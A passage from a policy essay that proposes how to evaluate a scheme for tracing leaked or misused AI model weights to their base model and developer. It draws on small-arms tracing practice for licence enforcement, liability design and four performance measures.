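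Licence enforcement works against a company with an address and customers. A court can order the company to pay, give credit or stop selling a product, even if a million other copies of the model exist. But many licence disputes are about money and reputation, so a government shouldn't count a win in one as a reduction in harm.

Liability is harder to design. A trace can identify the developer of the base model but doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. A court would also want to know, for example, whether the developer had tested the model against hostile fine-tuning before release. In 2005, Congress shielded gun manufacturers and dealers from many lawsuits over criminal misuse. For weights, liability could also discourage marking, because a developer that fingerprints its models is easier to sue than one that doesn't. A legislature that wants both liability and marking could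 offer some protection to developers who marked and tested their models, or count a missing mark against a developer.

Finding the leaker matters even if the leaked model stays online forever, because the developer can stop supplying that customer and the other thirty-nine hospitals will learn that leaks have consequences.

Patterns across many traces could help with weights too, but only after adjusting for popularity. In the August 2026 derivative counts, Qwen accounts for about 52 per cent of the derivatives of the Qwen, Google and Meta families combined. If half of the incidents involving those families traced back to Qwen, that would show only that people use Qwen a lot. A derivative, uploader or reseller that kept appearing would be more informative. If an account has published thirty models with their safeguards removed and several of them turn up in fraud cases, it is the nearest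 equivalent to the Milwaukee shop, and a platform can close it.

### Measures for a weights scheme

Small-arms officials already publish measures of this kind. SEESAC's *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) Reporting Framework* (2026) covers the Western Balkans, where national small-arms commissions collect the data for 11 indicators. EU member states supply figures for one indicator and an annual regional survey for another, so the commissions don't provide all the evidence on their own work. A scheme for tracing model weights should also get some of its evidence from outside, and it should publish at least four measures.

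One measure of a tracing scheme is the share of incidents in which it identifies the base model. Suppose that AI models played a part in 200 serious incidents in a year, investigators recovered the weights in 80 of them, and examiners named a base model in 60 of those. The scheme identified the base model in 75 per cent of the cases with recovered weights but in only 30 per cent of all cases. It should publish both numbers, or it will repeat the flaw in indicator 16.4.2, which can rise when criminals switch to untraceable guns.

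The **false attribution rate** is the share of attributions that identify the wrong base model. The right answer is seldom known in real cases, so an independent laboratory should mix test files of known ancestry into the examiners' ordinary work, without telling them which files are tests. Some should descend from a model missing from the examiners' reference set, so that the correct answer is that no candidate fits. Even if the examiners made no errors on a hundred such files, the result would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, three of the 60 attributions above would point to the wrong developer.

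**Time to answer** should be measured from the request to the first usable answer, and unanswered requests must stay in the calculation. If a scheme got answers to only 40 per cent of its requests, as Conflict Armament Research did for weapons, the median request would never be answered, even if every answer that did come arrived within a week. For takedowns, the share of requests answered within three days is a better guide than any average.

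For each identified model, the scheme should record whether anyone removed a file, warned users, enforced a licence, sued a developer, cut off a recipient or did nothing. The share of models that led to no action may be the most important figure, given how many negligent American gun dealers keep their licences. Someone should also search other platforms for copies thirty days after each takedown.

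A scheme could do well on all four and still not reduce harm. To find out, a government would have to record incidents for at least a year before the scheme begins, then introduce it on some platforms before others. The later platforms would serve as a comparison, as other cities did for Chicago. Without a comparison, a rise in incidents caused by more capable models could hide the scheme's benefit.

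There may also be too few serious incidents at first to show whether tracing works. If the participating platforms went from 20 incidents in one year to 15 in the next, the fall could easily be due to chance. For the first few years, the evaluators would need to measure something that happens more often, such as how many times people download a forbidden file before the platform removes it.
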